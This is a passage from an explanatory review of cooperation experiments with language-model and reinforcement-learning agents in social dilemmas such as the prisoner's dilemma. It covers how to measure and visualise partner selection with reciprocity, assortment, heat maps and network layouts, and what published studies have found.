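Zúñiga Bolívar also cites Payne and Alloui-Cros as independent support for the view that Google's models are aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative. But the two studies measure different things. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to defect when matches were short. Zúñiga Bolívar prompted it to write aggressive strategies, and the result depends on how well those did against its cooperative ones. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, which used a different game and older models, ranked OpenAI's model as the least cooperative of three. Knowing which company made an agent's model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model and prompt someone intends to use.

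### Selection among existing models

The *CoopEval* researchers studied what would happen if users moved to whichever existing model earned the most. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a shared pot
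- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other's price
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.

Every possible match-up took place three times. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points. In the repeated versions, the prompt also gave the chance of another round as 80% (δ = 0.8) and showed the last three rounds. These matches in fact all lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers weighted each round by the chance of reaching it. This kept random match lengths from affecting the scores.

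They report three measures. The first is a model's **mean payoff** over all match-ups, which is what it would earn on average in an equal mix of the six models.

The next measure is the **payoff after replicator dynamics**. The researchers start with equal shares for all models. At each step, they multiply each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescale the shares to add up to 100%. After 1,000 steps, they calculate what each model would earn against the resulting population. If one model always earns 0.05 points more than another, the ratio of their shares grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over 1,000 steps. With only three matches per match-up, some of these small payoff differences may be due to chance.

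The **deviation rating** treats the choice of a model as a game in which each user picks a model and receives the points it earned against the other users' models. A hypothetical adviser draws a model for each user from a set of probabilities that everyone knows. These probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no user can expect to gain by ignoring the advice and always choosing one particular model. The method looks for the equilibrium in which users would lose the most by ignoring the adviser, and rates each model by how little a user would lose by switching to it.

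Suppose the only two models are one that always cooperates and one that always defects, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In equilibrium, both users choose the defector and earn 1 point. Switching to the defector changes nothing, so its rating is 0. Switching to the cooperator lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, so its rating is −1. Adding a second copy of either model leaves these ratings unchanged, but it can change mean payoffs and tournament scores. The defector ranks first because a deviation rating does not measure whether a model is good for the group.

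The next table gives the population's average payoff before and after replicator dynamics. Payoffs in all four games are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Equal shares | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| All four games, played once | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| All four games, repeated | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | 1.097 | 1.000 |
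| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | 1.770 | 1.977 |

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is always 1 plus the cooperation rate, which means cooperation rose from 77% to 98% in the repeated game and fell from 10% to zero in the single-round game. Much of the increase across all four games came from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where before selection the models achieved only about a third of the possible gain from cooperation.

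The simulations in *CoopEval* used the same recorded matches throughout and only gave more weight to models that earned more, so the models themselves did not change. The paper's lay summary on the conference's website describes the simulations as environments in which "one can adapt the AI models over time", which readers might mistake for a claim that the models learned to cooperate.

In the single-round games, GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated about half the time in most of them. It earned the least, so its share of the population shrank and most of the remaining cooperation disappeared. In the repeated games, models that sustained cooperation with each other earned more and spread. The final figure of 0.992 shows that some of the six models can do very well together, but not that the original mixture would. The simulations also didn't include an agent designed to exploit the others.

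The best model depends on the measure. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 had the highest mean payoff (1.815) and the best rank by deviation rating, but Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest payoff after selection (1.974). The highest and lowest mean payoffs differed by only 0.11 points.

Changing δ to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't mean that the models ignored future rounds, because TFT can deter both constant defection and alternation at those two values and at the original one. Payne and Alloui-Cros's 75% tournament was a better test of how the models respond to future rounds, because its δ was well below the threshold for deterrence.

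Cooperation was more fragile when partners changed. When models met a new partner every round and could see that partner's recent moves, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.41, compared with 1.77 for a fixed partner. When they could also see how the partner's earlier opponents had behaved, it was 1.36. The researchers couldn't run replicator dynamics on these results because each model's payoff depended on the whole group rather than on separate match-ups.

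### Do newer models leave groups worse off?

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, a 2026 study by some of the researchers behind the original Moran experiment, reports worse group outcomes with newer models. This appears to conflict with Zúñiga Bolívar's finding that the cooperative bias persists. The larger study simulates cultural evolution among hundreds of agents instead of a Moran process among twelve. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the number of agents or the selection process may explain the different results, but leaves the question open.

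Population size alone is an unlikely explanation. In nine of Zúñiga Bolívar's twelve combinations, cooperative agents earn more than aggressive ones in any mixture of the two, at least without noise. In the other three, aggressive agents earn more only if they make up over 70% of the population. Chance matters less in a large population, so if the two types start in equal numbers and the payoffs stay the same, aggressive agents should take over even less often. This reasoning applies only if agents play in pairs. In larger groups, a player often can't punish a defector without also hurting cooperators, and the *CoopEval* models did much worse in the three-player public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

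The coding method doesn't explain the difference either, since models coded their own strategies in both studies. Different selection rules might explain it, but testing that would require running both rules on the same strategies.

Another possibility is that the two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Zúñiga Bolívar records which attitude takes over, while the larger study measures how well the group does. We can use the published payoff tables to compare both measures for the same models. The next table shows the average points per round, without noise, in a large population where half the agents are aggressive and half are cooperative.

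| Prompt | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.11 | 1.54 | 1.85 | 1.94 |
| Prose | 2.21 | 2.42 | 2.14 | 1.92 |
| Refine | 2.57 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 2.76 |

A group can become worse off even as aggression becomes less successful. With the refine prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive agents took over in 19% of runs with ChatGPT-4o and only 4% with GPT-5.4 Mini, yet the average payoff in the mixed population fell from 2.57 to 1.67. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive agents rarely take over because they earn little from anyone, but while they are present, the cooperative agents who meet them also earn little. These data don't show a general decline, since GPT-5.4 Mini does worse than ChatGPT-4o in three of the six comparisons and better in the other three.

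## How do heat maps and networks show who selects whom?

When agents choose their own partners, an agent's results depend partly on who chooses it, but scores and cooperation rates don't show who chose whom. Researchers therefore log every choice and draw the totals as a heat map or a network. Both are easy to misread, because even random choices can produce what looks like a pattern.

### From a log to a picture

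Suppose four agents each choose one partner per episode and then play. After three episodes, the log looks like this:

| Episode | Ann chose | Bob chose | Carol chose | Dan chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | Ann | Ann | Carol |
| 2 | Bob | Carol | Ann | Ann |
| 3 | Carol | Ann | Bob | Ann |

The selection matrix has a row for each chooser and a column for each possible partner. The entry in row i and column j, written wᵢⱼ, is the number of times agent i chose agent j.

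| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 2 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Dan | 2 | 0 | 1 | – |
| **Times chosen** | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The number of times others chose agent j is its column total, Σᵢ wᵢⱼ. If agents can't refuse to play, each agent's number of games is the number of choices it made plus the number of times others chose it. Ann therefore plays nine games and Dan plays three.

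A heat map shows each count as a colour, usually darker for higher counts. An interaction network draws agents as points and choices as arrows, with thicker arrows for higher counts.

Neither figure shows what happened in the games. Dan may choose Ann because he wants to cooperate with her or to exploit her. To help tell which, researchers can add a second matrix that gives the outcomes for each pair. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) instead colours the points in some of its networks by each agent's most common outcome in the last 100 rounds. With four possible outcomes, the most common one may account for little more than a quarter of an agent's games.

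Some networks show games instead of choices. Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994), in *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied agents that could refuse an offer to play. Two agents that chose each other played only one game. The lines in the network had no direction, so they can't show whether Dan keeps choosing Ann or Ann keeps choosing Dan.

### What random choice looks like

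Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, used populations of 16 reinforcement learners, with eight agents of one type and one each of eight other types. An agent can't choose itself, so it has 15 possible partners. If all agents chose at random:

- a minority agent would pick the majority type 8/15 of the time (53%)
- a majority agent would pick its own type 7/15 of the time (47%), because only seven others share its type
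- either would pick any particular minority agent 1/15 of the time (6.7%).

In a heat map with one column per type, the majority column would therefore be much darker than the others, even though nobody preferred that type. The majority type would receive exactly half of all choices, which is why Tennant and colleagues draw a reference line at 50% in their popularity chart.

Dividing the observed number of choices by the number expected by chance removes this effect. Suppose a minority agent gives 60% of its choices to the majority type and 20% to one other minority agent, and the shares expected by chance are 8/15 and 1/15. The majority's cell has three times as many choices, but the ratios are 0.60/(8/15), or about 1.1, and 0.20/(1/15), or 3. The agent chooses the majority type about as often as expected by chance and the other minority agent three times as often as expected by chance.

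Exploration also affects the counts, because the agents in this experiment chose a partner at random 10% of the time. These random choices are spread evenly over the 15 candidates, so a partner that an agent never deliberately chooses still gets about 0.7% of its choices, or about 200 over 30,000 episodes. An agent that always chose at random would choose each partner about 2,000 times, and an agent that always preferred the same partner would choose it about 27,200 times. A count of about 200 is therefore not evidence that an agent was occasionally interested in a partner.

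### Are choices returned?

Two groups can have the same popularity totals but very different relationships. Suppose that in one group, Ann chooses Bob, Bob chooses Carol, Carol chooses Dan and Dan chooses Ann. In another, Ann and Bob choose each other, and so do Carol and Dan. Everyone is chosen once in both groups, but only the second group has partnerships.

Reciprocity measures this difference. It is the share of choices that the other agent returns. Squartini, Picciolo and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocity of weighted networks*, define it by taking the smaller of the two counts for each pair:

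r = Σᵢ Σⱼ min(wᵢⱼ, wⱼᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ.

Both sums exclude i = j and count each pair in both directions. Reciprocity is 0 in the ring and 1 in the two mutual pairs. In the three-episode log, it is 8/12, or 0.67.

Squartini and colleagues warn that the raw value means little until researchers compare it with the value expected by chance. A long log shows why. For 16 agents that choose at random, the expected reciprocity depends heavily on the number of episodes:

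| Episodes in the matrix | Reciprocity under random choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 100 | about 0.79 |
| 30,000 | about 0.99 |

If agents choose partners at random, the agent that one chooses has a 1/15 chance of choosing it back in a single episode. Over thousands of episodes, any two agents choose each other roughly the same number of times, so nearly every choice has a counterpart. Equal counts are therefore not evidence that agents respond to each other. The difference between two counts isn't a good measure either, since 0 and 10 differ by as much as 10,000 and 10,010.

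To correct for chance, Squartini and colleagues calculate

ρ = (r − r_chance)/(1 − r_chance),

which is 0 when agents return choices as often as chance predicts and 1 when they return all of them. Even this doesn't show that one choice caused another. If all agents choose at the same moment, two agents may choose each other without either responding. A more direct test would compare how often Bob chooses Ann just after she has chosen him with how often he chooses her at other times.

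### Does like choose like?

Assortment is the tendency of agents to choose others of their own type. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, measures it with a table of choices by type. Let eₛₛ be the share of all choices that type s makes within its own type. Let pₛ be the share of choices that type s makes, and qₛ the share that it receives. The assortment coefficient is

A = (Σₛ eₛₛ − Σₛ pₛqₛ)/(1 − Σₛ pₛqₛ).

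It equals 1 if all choices stay within a type. *Characterization of complex networks* describes the same kind of table for weighted networks, where each entry is the total weight of the links between two types.

Suppose Ann and Bob are cooperators and Carol and Dan are defectors. In five of the twelve choices in the log, the chooser picks someone of the same type. Each type makes half the choices. Cooperators receive three-quarters of them and defectors the rest, so Σpₛqₛ is 1/2 and A is −1/6.

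In a group of four agents, a value of −1/6 means that agents choose their own type slightly more often than chance predicts, although the negative value looks like avoidance. Newman's formula gives 0 for random mixing if agents can choose themselves. When they can't, random choice gives −1/(N−1) in a group of N agents, whatever the mix of types. This is −1/3 for four agents and −1/15 for 16.

A also depends on how researchers group the types. In the populations with eight majority agents, each minority agent is the only one of its type, so it can't choose its own type. If the majority agents chose only one another, and the minority agents chose only one another and did so equally often, A would be 0.30. If the eight minority types were combined into a single group, A would be 1 for the same choices.

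The coefficient A measures whether cooperators and defectors differ in whom they choose, so it can also be near 0 when cooperators do find each other. For example, if every agent chooses only cooperators, A is exactly 0 because both types have the same preference.

Newman also gives a method for estimating the statistical error that treats each link as an independent measurement. With 16 agents and 30,000 episodes, there are 480,000 choices, so the estimated error would be tiny. But a learning agent's choices are not independent, because what it learns in one episode affects many later ones, so the variation between separate runs is a better guide to the uncertainty.

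### Comparing with shuffled choices

The simple formulas for chance assume that all agents are equally popular. If some are much more popular than others, researchers can estimate the chance level by shuffling the log:

1. Take all the choices from one episode and randomly reassign the chosen partners among the choosers.
2. Reject the result if any agent has received itself as a partner, and try again.
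3. Repeat this for every episode, then calculate reciprocity or assortment from the shuffled log.
4. Produce perhaps 1,000 shuffled logs and count how many have a value at least as high as the real one.

In every episode, the shuffle changes who chose each agent but not how often it was chosen. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) explains the assortment coefficient similarly, as a comparison with a randomly rewired network in which each type keeps its total number of links.

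Because this shuffle keeps each agent's popularity fixed, it can't show whether an agent is unusually popular. That question needs the 1/15 baseline. Squartini and colleagues found that the choice of baseline can reverse a result. They compared 70 real networks with three models of chance. Five networks of lending between banks were slightly more reciprocal than chance (0.02 to 0.07) under the model that preserved each bank's incoming and outgoing totals. Under the two models that assumed these totals were balanced, the same networks were much less reciprocal than chance (−0.26 to −0.40). Evaluators who claim that agents return choices "more than chance" therefore need to specify what their chance model kept fixed.

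### Counting moves or counting agents

Partner selection can also distort the cooperation rate, because popular agents play more games. Consider two agents that always cooperate and eight that always defect. The cooperators choose each other, and each defector chooses a cooperator. This produces ten games and twenty moves:

| Games | Number | Cooperative moves | Defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 2 | 4 | 0 |
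| Defector with cooperator | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 8 |

The cooperation rate is 60%, although only 20% of the agents ever cooperate. If all agents chose partners at random, the expected rate would be 20%. The increase comes entirely from whom the agents choose, and in eight of the ten games a defector exploits a cooperator.

The two ways of counting also lead to different conclusions about payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperator earns 6 points from its two games with the other cooperator and nothing from its games with the defectors. Each defector plays one game and earns 5 points. Cooperators therefore earn more per episode, but defectors earn more per game, with 5 points compared with an average of 1.

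Researchers can avoid confusion by reporting the rate per move alongside the rate per agent, which is the average of the agents' individual cooperation rates. The two rates also differ in real experiments. In one setting, Son and colleagues explain, cooperative agents faced several opponents in a round, whereas defectors mostly played only the agent they had chosen.

This can happen even when agents can't choose their partners freely. The Out-for-Tat rule, which gives everyone except mutual cooperators a new random partner, has a similar effect. The formulas in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* imply that if an agent cooperates in the first round, the probability that its next partner cooperates is the mean of the population's cooperation rates plus their variance. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the mean is 0.5 and the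 variance is 0.25. A cooperator's next partner therefore cooperates 75% of the time and a defector's 50% of the time, so the opponents an agent meets are no longer a fair sample of the population.

### What averages hide

The heat maps by Tennant and colleagues add up selections over all 30,000 episodes, while their popularity chart covers only the last 100. The heat maps can therefore hide changes over time. An agent that chose Bob throughout the first half of the run and Carol throughout the second would appear to have no preference between them. Smucker and colleagues note that early interactions reflect the agents' attempts to learn about their environment and rarely represent their long-term behaviour.

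The remedy is to draw separate matrices for different stages of the run. Anastassacos and colleagues similarly drew networks for selected episodes. But shorter windows are noisier. If 16 agents choose at random for 100 episodes, each agent chooses each of the others 6.7 times on average, but about eight of the 240 cells in the matrix will show 12 or more choices.

Window length also affects measures of inequality. Son and colleagues report the Gini coefficient of selections for every 100 rounds in a population of 32. If their agents chose at random, the coefficient would be about 0.5 after one round and about 0.05 after 100. Researchers should therefore compare Gini coefficients only between windows of the same length.

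Averaging selection matrices over runs can hide who selects whom. Four agents can form two mutual pairs in three different ways. If a simulation produces each of these equally often, the average matrix has the same count for every pair of agents, as it would if they had chosen at random, even though each agent chose only one partner within each run. Averaging can also make rings, in which each agent selects the next, look reciprocal. Four agents can form six such rings, each with a reciprocity of 0, but the average of the six matrices is uniform and has a reciprocity of 1.

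Smucker and colleagues observed partnerships that depended on chance in this way. Each agent estimated the payoff it would get from each of the others, starting at 3. After each game, the new estimate was 70% of the old one plus 30% of the points just earned. Some agents defected against each new partner once and then cooperated. Mutual defection pays 1 point, so the estimate fell to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1, or 2.4, and the agent moved on to another it hadn't yet played. Once it had played them all, its estimates were equal and it picked a partner at random. This time both cooperated, which raised the estimate to 2.58, so the agent kept choosing that partner. In another run, it might have settled on a different one.

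Researchers can preserve these patterns by calculating each measure within a run and then averaging the results. For example, when agents form two mutual pairs, the share of an agent's choices that goes to its favourite partner is 100% in every run but only 33% in the average matrix. Son and colleagues show networks from single runs and report the inequality of selections as an average over 20 runs, with confidence intervals.

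Averaging across runs preserves differences between types better than partnerships between individual agents, because each type has the same label in every run. An average heat map can show that selfish agents tend to choose kind ones, but not whether two of the eight identical majority agents formed a lasting partnership.

### What the drawing adds

Most of these networks use a force-directed layout, which pulls linked points together as if elastic strings joined them, while other forces push points apart. Anastassacos and colleagues say that agents that interact more often appear closer together in their drawings, and Tennant and colleagues say that theirs place popular agents nearer the centre.

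The positions of points in a network drawing are an unreliable guide to their connections. Jones, Mair and McNally (2018) explain in *Visualizing Psychological Networks* that force-directed layouts are designed to have few crossing lines and links of similar length. Two strongly connected points may therefore end up far apart, and a point in the middle need not have many connections. Similar networks may also produce very different drawings.

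Distance in a network drawing can't always match the data, because at most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another. If 16 agents choose one another equally often, any drawing must still place some pairs closer together than others. *Ten simple rules to create biological network figures for communication* warns that readers tend to interpret nearby points as related even when their positions have no meaning.

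Readers can most safely judge the strength of a connection by the count or the thickness of the arrow. *Nine quick tips for analyzing network data* recommends describing the layout clearly, since the positions are not part of the data. To compare several stages of a run, researchers can keep every agent in the same place, for example on a circle. Jones and colleagues suggest multidimensional scaling for layouts in which distance is meant to show the strength of connections. This method places strongly connected points close together, as far as two dimensions allow, and gives a "stress" value that shows how badly the distances fit the data. To use it for partner choices, researchers would first have to combine the counts in the two directions, because a pair of points has only one distance between them.

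Networks often leave out weak connections, and the cut-off can create structure or hide it. Tennant and colleagues draw only the top 15% of pairs. If each direction counts separately, that is 36 of the 240 possible arrows, and a network of random choices would also have 36. Smucker and colleagues use a cut-off they call "somewhat ad hoc", which is the mean minus two standard deviations when the counts vary little. Random play among their 30 agents gave a mean of about 10 games per pair and a standard deviation of 3 to 4, so the cut-off would be between 2 and 4 and almost every line would remain. Random choices can therefore look like a few strong ties under the first rule and a fully connected population under the second. Drawing only the arrows whose counts exceed those in nearly all of the shuffled logs would avoid both impressions.

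Colour scales cause a similar problem in heat maps. If the darkest colour marks the highest count in each panel, a cell with 2,000 choices may be the darkest in one panel and almost white in the next. Even within one panel, a favourite with 27,200 choices makes it hard to distinguish a partner chosen 2,000 times, as chance predicts, from one chosen 200 times through exploration. Researchers can solve both problems by colouring the ratio of observed to expected choices on the same scale in every panel, with a neutral colour at 1 and equal steps for each doubling or halving.

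## What have partner-selection experiments shown?

Agents that choose their partners usually end up cooperating more than agents that meet partners at random. But in several experiments, agents chose cooperators in order to exploit them, and in one, some populations stopped playing altogether. The results depend on what the agents can see, whether they can refuse a partner and which outcomes their rewards favour.

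### Choosing and refusing

Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues (1994), in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied populations of 30 simple programs that could choose and refuse partners. As in the study by Smucker and colleagues, each program estimated the points it would earn from every other program. Each estimate started at 3, and each new result was given a weight of 30%. In every round, a program offered to play the one with the highest estimate, and it refused offers from any program whose estimate had fallen below 1.6.

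With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player using this rule keeps playing with a partner that exploits it once, but not with one that exploits it twice in a row. When a player cooperates with a constant defector, its estimate of that partner falls from 3 to 2.1 and then to 1.47, and it refuses the defector from then on. Two players that always defect stop playing each other after four games. A player earns 1 point when another player refuses its offer, and 1.6 points for a round in which it neither makes nor accepts an offer. After 150 rounds, the 20 programs with the highest average payoffs survived, and their offspring replaced the other ten.

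Most populations became almost fully cooperative. In 40 runs with the settings above, average payoffs mostly stayed near either 3 points, the payoff for full cooperation, or about 2.7, the level in populations whose players typically defected once against each of the others and then cooperated. In 40 comparison runs with random partners and no refusal, many populations never reached full cooperation, and their payoffs settled at many different levels. This is good evidence that choice and refusal together promote cooperation, but it can't show which matters more, because the comparison runs removed both.

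In some populations, everyone became isolated. The players defected against one another a few times, found every partner intolerable and stopped making offers. Ashlock and colleagues call such players "wallflowers". Isolation became more common when the payoffs for being refused or staying out were higher, and when players were quicker to refuse. For example, if the old estimate counts for 40% instead of 70%, a single exploitation lowers it from 3 to 1.2 and ends the relationship.

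Isolation also depended on the starting population. On average, only about 1.5 of the 30 randomly generated programs would always cooperate with a copy of themselves. A lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with, so it often dies out before it can multiply. When the researchers doubled the population to 60 and allowed more rounds at two settings that had previously produced isolation, no population became isolated.

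In another experiment, each program inherited its own threshold for refusing partners. The average threshold settled at about 2.1. Above that level, a player refuses a partner after being exploited once. Payoffs averaged about 2.8 points, generally lower than with the fixed threshold of 1.6, partly because stricter populations more often ended in isolation. Refusing defectors quickly may therefore protect a player but leave the population worse off.

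### What a rate over games misses

A cooperation rate calculated from games played can't show isolation. Suppose ten players always cooperate and twenty always defect. Under the original settings, the cooperators refuse each defector after two games, and the defectors refuse one another after four. Once the defectors have run out of partners, only cooperators are still playing, so the cooperation rate is 100% even though two-thirds of the population is isolated. If everyone is isolated, there are no moves, so no rate can be calculated.

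The average payoff can also be ambiguous. A fully isolated population earns 1.6 points per player per round. Players also average 1.6 points per game if both partners cooperate in 30% of games and both defect in the rest. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by reporting how many games each agent played.

Popularity can be just as misleading, because players may favor a partner they were able to exploit once. Ashlock and colleagues describe a population of "Bobs", who defect in their first game with a new partner and then cooperate, and an occasional "Raquel", who always cooperates. When two Bobs first meet, each earns 1 point and lowers the payoff he expects from the other to 2.4. A Bob's first game with Raquel earns him 5 points and raises the payoff he expects from her to 3.6, so he keeps choosing her, and they both cooperate from then on.

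At first, Raquel does best, since most of her many games are mutually cooperative. But as Raquels multiply, each Bob can exploit several of them, and eventually the Bobs score higher and the Raquels usually die out. During these episodes, the population's average payoff rises slightly above 3 points, even though the two players in any game can average at most 3 points. This is possible because the researchers averaged each player's payoffs before averaging across players, so a Raquel's many games count no more than a Bob's few.

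### Choosing without refusal

In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, which predates today's language-model agents, reinforcement learners chose partners by their last moves, and the chosen partners couldn't refuse. Over 14 runs, the researchers identified four phases:

| Phase | Approximate episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 2,500 | To defect, while still choosing partners badly |
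| 2 | 2,500 to 5,000 | To choose partners that had just cooperated, and mostly to defect against them |
| 3 | 5,000 to 15,000 | To retaliate against defectors and cooperate with cooperators |
| 4 | After 15,000 | To keep up mutual cooperation, mostly by playing TFT |

In the second phase, agents exploited cooperators by choosing them as partners. At episode 2,500, for example, agents strongly favoured cooperators, but cooperators earned about as much as everyone else. Most agents were still playing ALLD in this phase, so a heat map from it could wrongly suggest that the population was rewarding good behaviour.

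By about episode 10,000, 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. The agents seem to have favoured cooperators, because random choice would probably have given 75% or less. Mutual cooperation had only just overtaken exploitation as the most common outcome, so at most half of all games were mutual cooperation and at most three-quarters of all moves were cooperative. Later in the run, the same 90% would be weaker evidence, because random choice also produces 90% if 90% of all agents have just cooperated.

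To test whether partner selection caused cooperation to spread, the researchers also ran the simulation with random pairing. Those agents quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate, which is good evidence that agents in this experiment needed partner selection to learn to cooperate. Even a clear preference for cooperators wouldn't have shown this, because most of the chosen partners would also be cooperators if the population had become cooperative for some other reason.

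However, partner selection alone wasn't enough to produce cooperation. Agents that made random moves more often passed through the phases faster but ended up cooperating less. Agents that explored too little didn't reach a cooperative outcome even with twice as many episodes.

Popularity also did not show which agents kept defectors in check. Agents could see only each other's last move, so an agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector and was less likely to be chosen. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and benefited when others punished defectors. They earned the most in the third phase, although the researchers conclude that cooperation depended on the TFT players.

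### Agents with different goals

The agents in that experiment all tried to maximise their own points. Tennant and colleagues mixed nine types of agent in populations of 16 to find out what happens when agents learn from different rewards. The payoffs were again 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the table, r is the agent's own points and q is its partner's.

| Type | Reward after each game |
|---|---|
| Selfish | r |
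| Utilitarian | r + q |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner whose last move was cooperative, otherwise 0 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 if both earn the same, 0 if one exploits the other |
| Anti-utilitarian | −(r + q) |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a partner whose last move was cooperative, otherwise 0 |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting, otherwise 0 |
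| Inequality | 1 if one exploits the other, 0 if both earn the same |

Tennant and colleagues set up nine populations, each with eight agents of a different majority type and one agent of every other type. They ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes, and agents again couldn't refuse when chosen as partners.

Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority. Utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents learned to cooperate almost always in every population, and together they made up ten of the 16 agents (62.5%) in each of these. Their own cooperation explains much of the high rate, so the rate is weak evidence that they made other agents more cooperative.

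The population with a deontological majority also had ten such agents, but its cooperation rate settled at about 60%. The deontological agents themselves almost always cooperated. The researchers attribute the lower rate to these agents choosing partners that defected against them.

### Were cooperative agents popular?

Cooperativeness made agents popular in some populations and unpopular in others. In most populations, the majority type tended to be the most popular, as its numbers alone would predict. Tennant and colleagues discuss three exceptions, based on their popularity chart and heat maps:

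| Majority type | Popular minority types | How these types behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Anti-utilitarian, aggression | Almost always defected |
| Malicious deontological | Deontological, kindness | Almost always cooperated |
| Selfish | Utilitarian and inequality, among others | Utilitarian agents cooperated; inequality agents did so only some of the time |

The deontological population is the most surprising because its majority agents mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggression agents, which exploited them. The agent that made the choice was usually the victim, whereas in the second phase of the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues it was usually the exploiter. An arrow in a selection network therefore doesn't show which of the two agents exploited the other.

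Tennant and colleagues explain that a deontological agent loses points only for defecting against a cooperator, so choosing a defector is the safest option. But an agent that reliably cooperates is just as safe with a cooperator. The difference probably comes from exploration. The agents moved at random 5% of the time, and half of those moves were defections. A deontological agent therefore defected by accident in 2.5% of its games, losing an average of 0.125 points per game with partners that had just cooperated and none with partners that had just defected. If this small difference made the agent prefer defectors, the preference might disappear in agents that never moved at random. The researchers found that a smaller penalty gave similar overall results, but that doesn't test this possibility, because any penalty makes defectors slightly safer.

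The anti-utilitarian agent in this population avoided the deontological majority and tended to choose the aggression agent. This fits its reward, which is higher when the two players' combined points are lower. Two defectors earn 2 points between them, while a defector and a cooperator earn 4. But the anti-utilitarian agent couldn't refuse the deontological agents that chose it, and the many points it earned from those games lowered its reward.

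In the malicious deontological population, by contrast, majority agents sought out cooperators because they earned their reward only by defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. High popularity among these agents was therefore a sign that an agent was easy to exploit.

Some apparent preferences have no such explanation. In the selfish population, most types chose selfish agents about as often as they chose others, but malicious deontological and aggression agents avoided them. This makes sense for malicious deontological agents, since selfish agents mostly defected. Tennant and colleagues don't explain why aggression agents did the same. An aggression agent earns 5 points for defecting against anyone, so once it has learned to defect, it has no reason to prefer one partner to another. Its choices might reflect chance or something that happened during learning. The same is true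 of kindness agents, which earn 5 points for cooperating with anyone.

### Did any type make selfish agents cooperate?

According to the paper's abstract, certain moral agents can steer selfish agents towards cooperation. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from one population, the one with an equality majority, where the selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time. With a utilitarian majority, it also cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. In the other populations, it learned to defect almost always.

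The researchers argue that the selfish agent's cooperation rate rose to about 40% because equality agents also cooperated about 40% of the time. But having partners that often cooperate isn't in itself a reason to cooperate, since selfish agents learned to defect among kindness agents, which cooperate much more often. A more likely reason is that equality agents reciprocate. They earn a reward when both players make the same move, and they can see their partner's last move, so copying it is often a good strategy. A selfish agent that has just cooperated can then expect more cooperation from them.

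The average of 40% doesn't show what the selfish agent learned, either. Except when exploring, these agents always make the same move in the same situation, so they can't learn to cooperate with a probability of 40%. The average would be 40% if the selfish agent copied each partner's last move and its partners cooperated 40% of the time. It would also be 40% if the agent always cooperated in 40% of runs and always defected in the rest. Calculating, for each run, how often the agent cooperated after its partner cooperated and how often it did so after its partner defected would distinguish these cases.

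In most of the other populations, selfish agents still cooperated slightly more often than the 5% that Tennant and colleagues give as the chance level. Under their exploration rule, the chance level is 2.5%, because half of the random moves are defections. They suggest that selfish agents sometimes cooperated so that others would choose them. This is possible, but their learning method averages over the games an agent played in an episode, so playing more games doesn't in itself make the agent value cooperation more.

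Tennant and colleagues do not report a version of the experiment with random pairing. Their results show that the selfish agent behaved differently in different populations, but not that partner selection caused the difference. A majority of equality agents might have had the same effect on a selfish agent that met its partners at random.

### What agents need to know

Newer experiments have tested how much agents need to know about one another. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) kept the rule that a chosen partner can't refuse, but let each agent remember only what others had done to it or what it had witnessed. They used populations of 30 agents and averaged the results over 20 simulations.

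When agents could rely only on their own experience, exploitation became the most common outcome, and fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. Random pairing, by contrast, typically leads to mutual defection. Some agents did learn to cooperate, but others couldn't learn about them without playing them first, and the cooperative group stopped growing. Exploitation persisted here, whereas it was a passing phase in the experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues.

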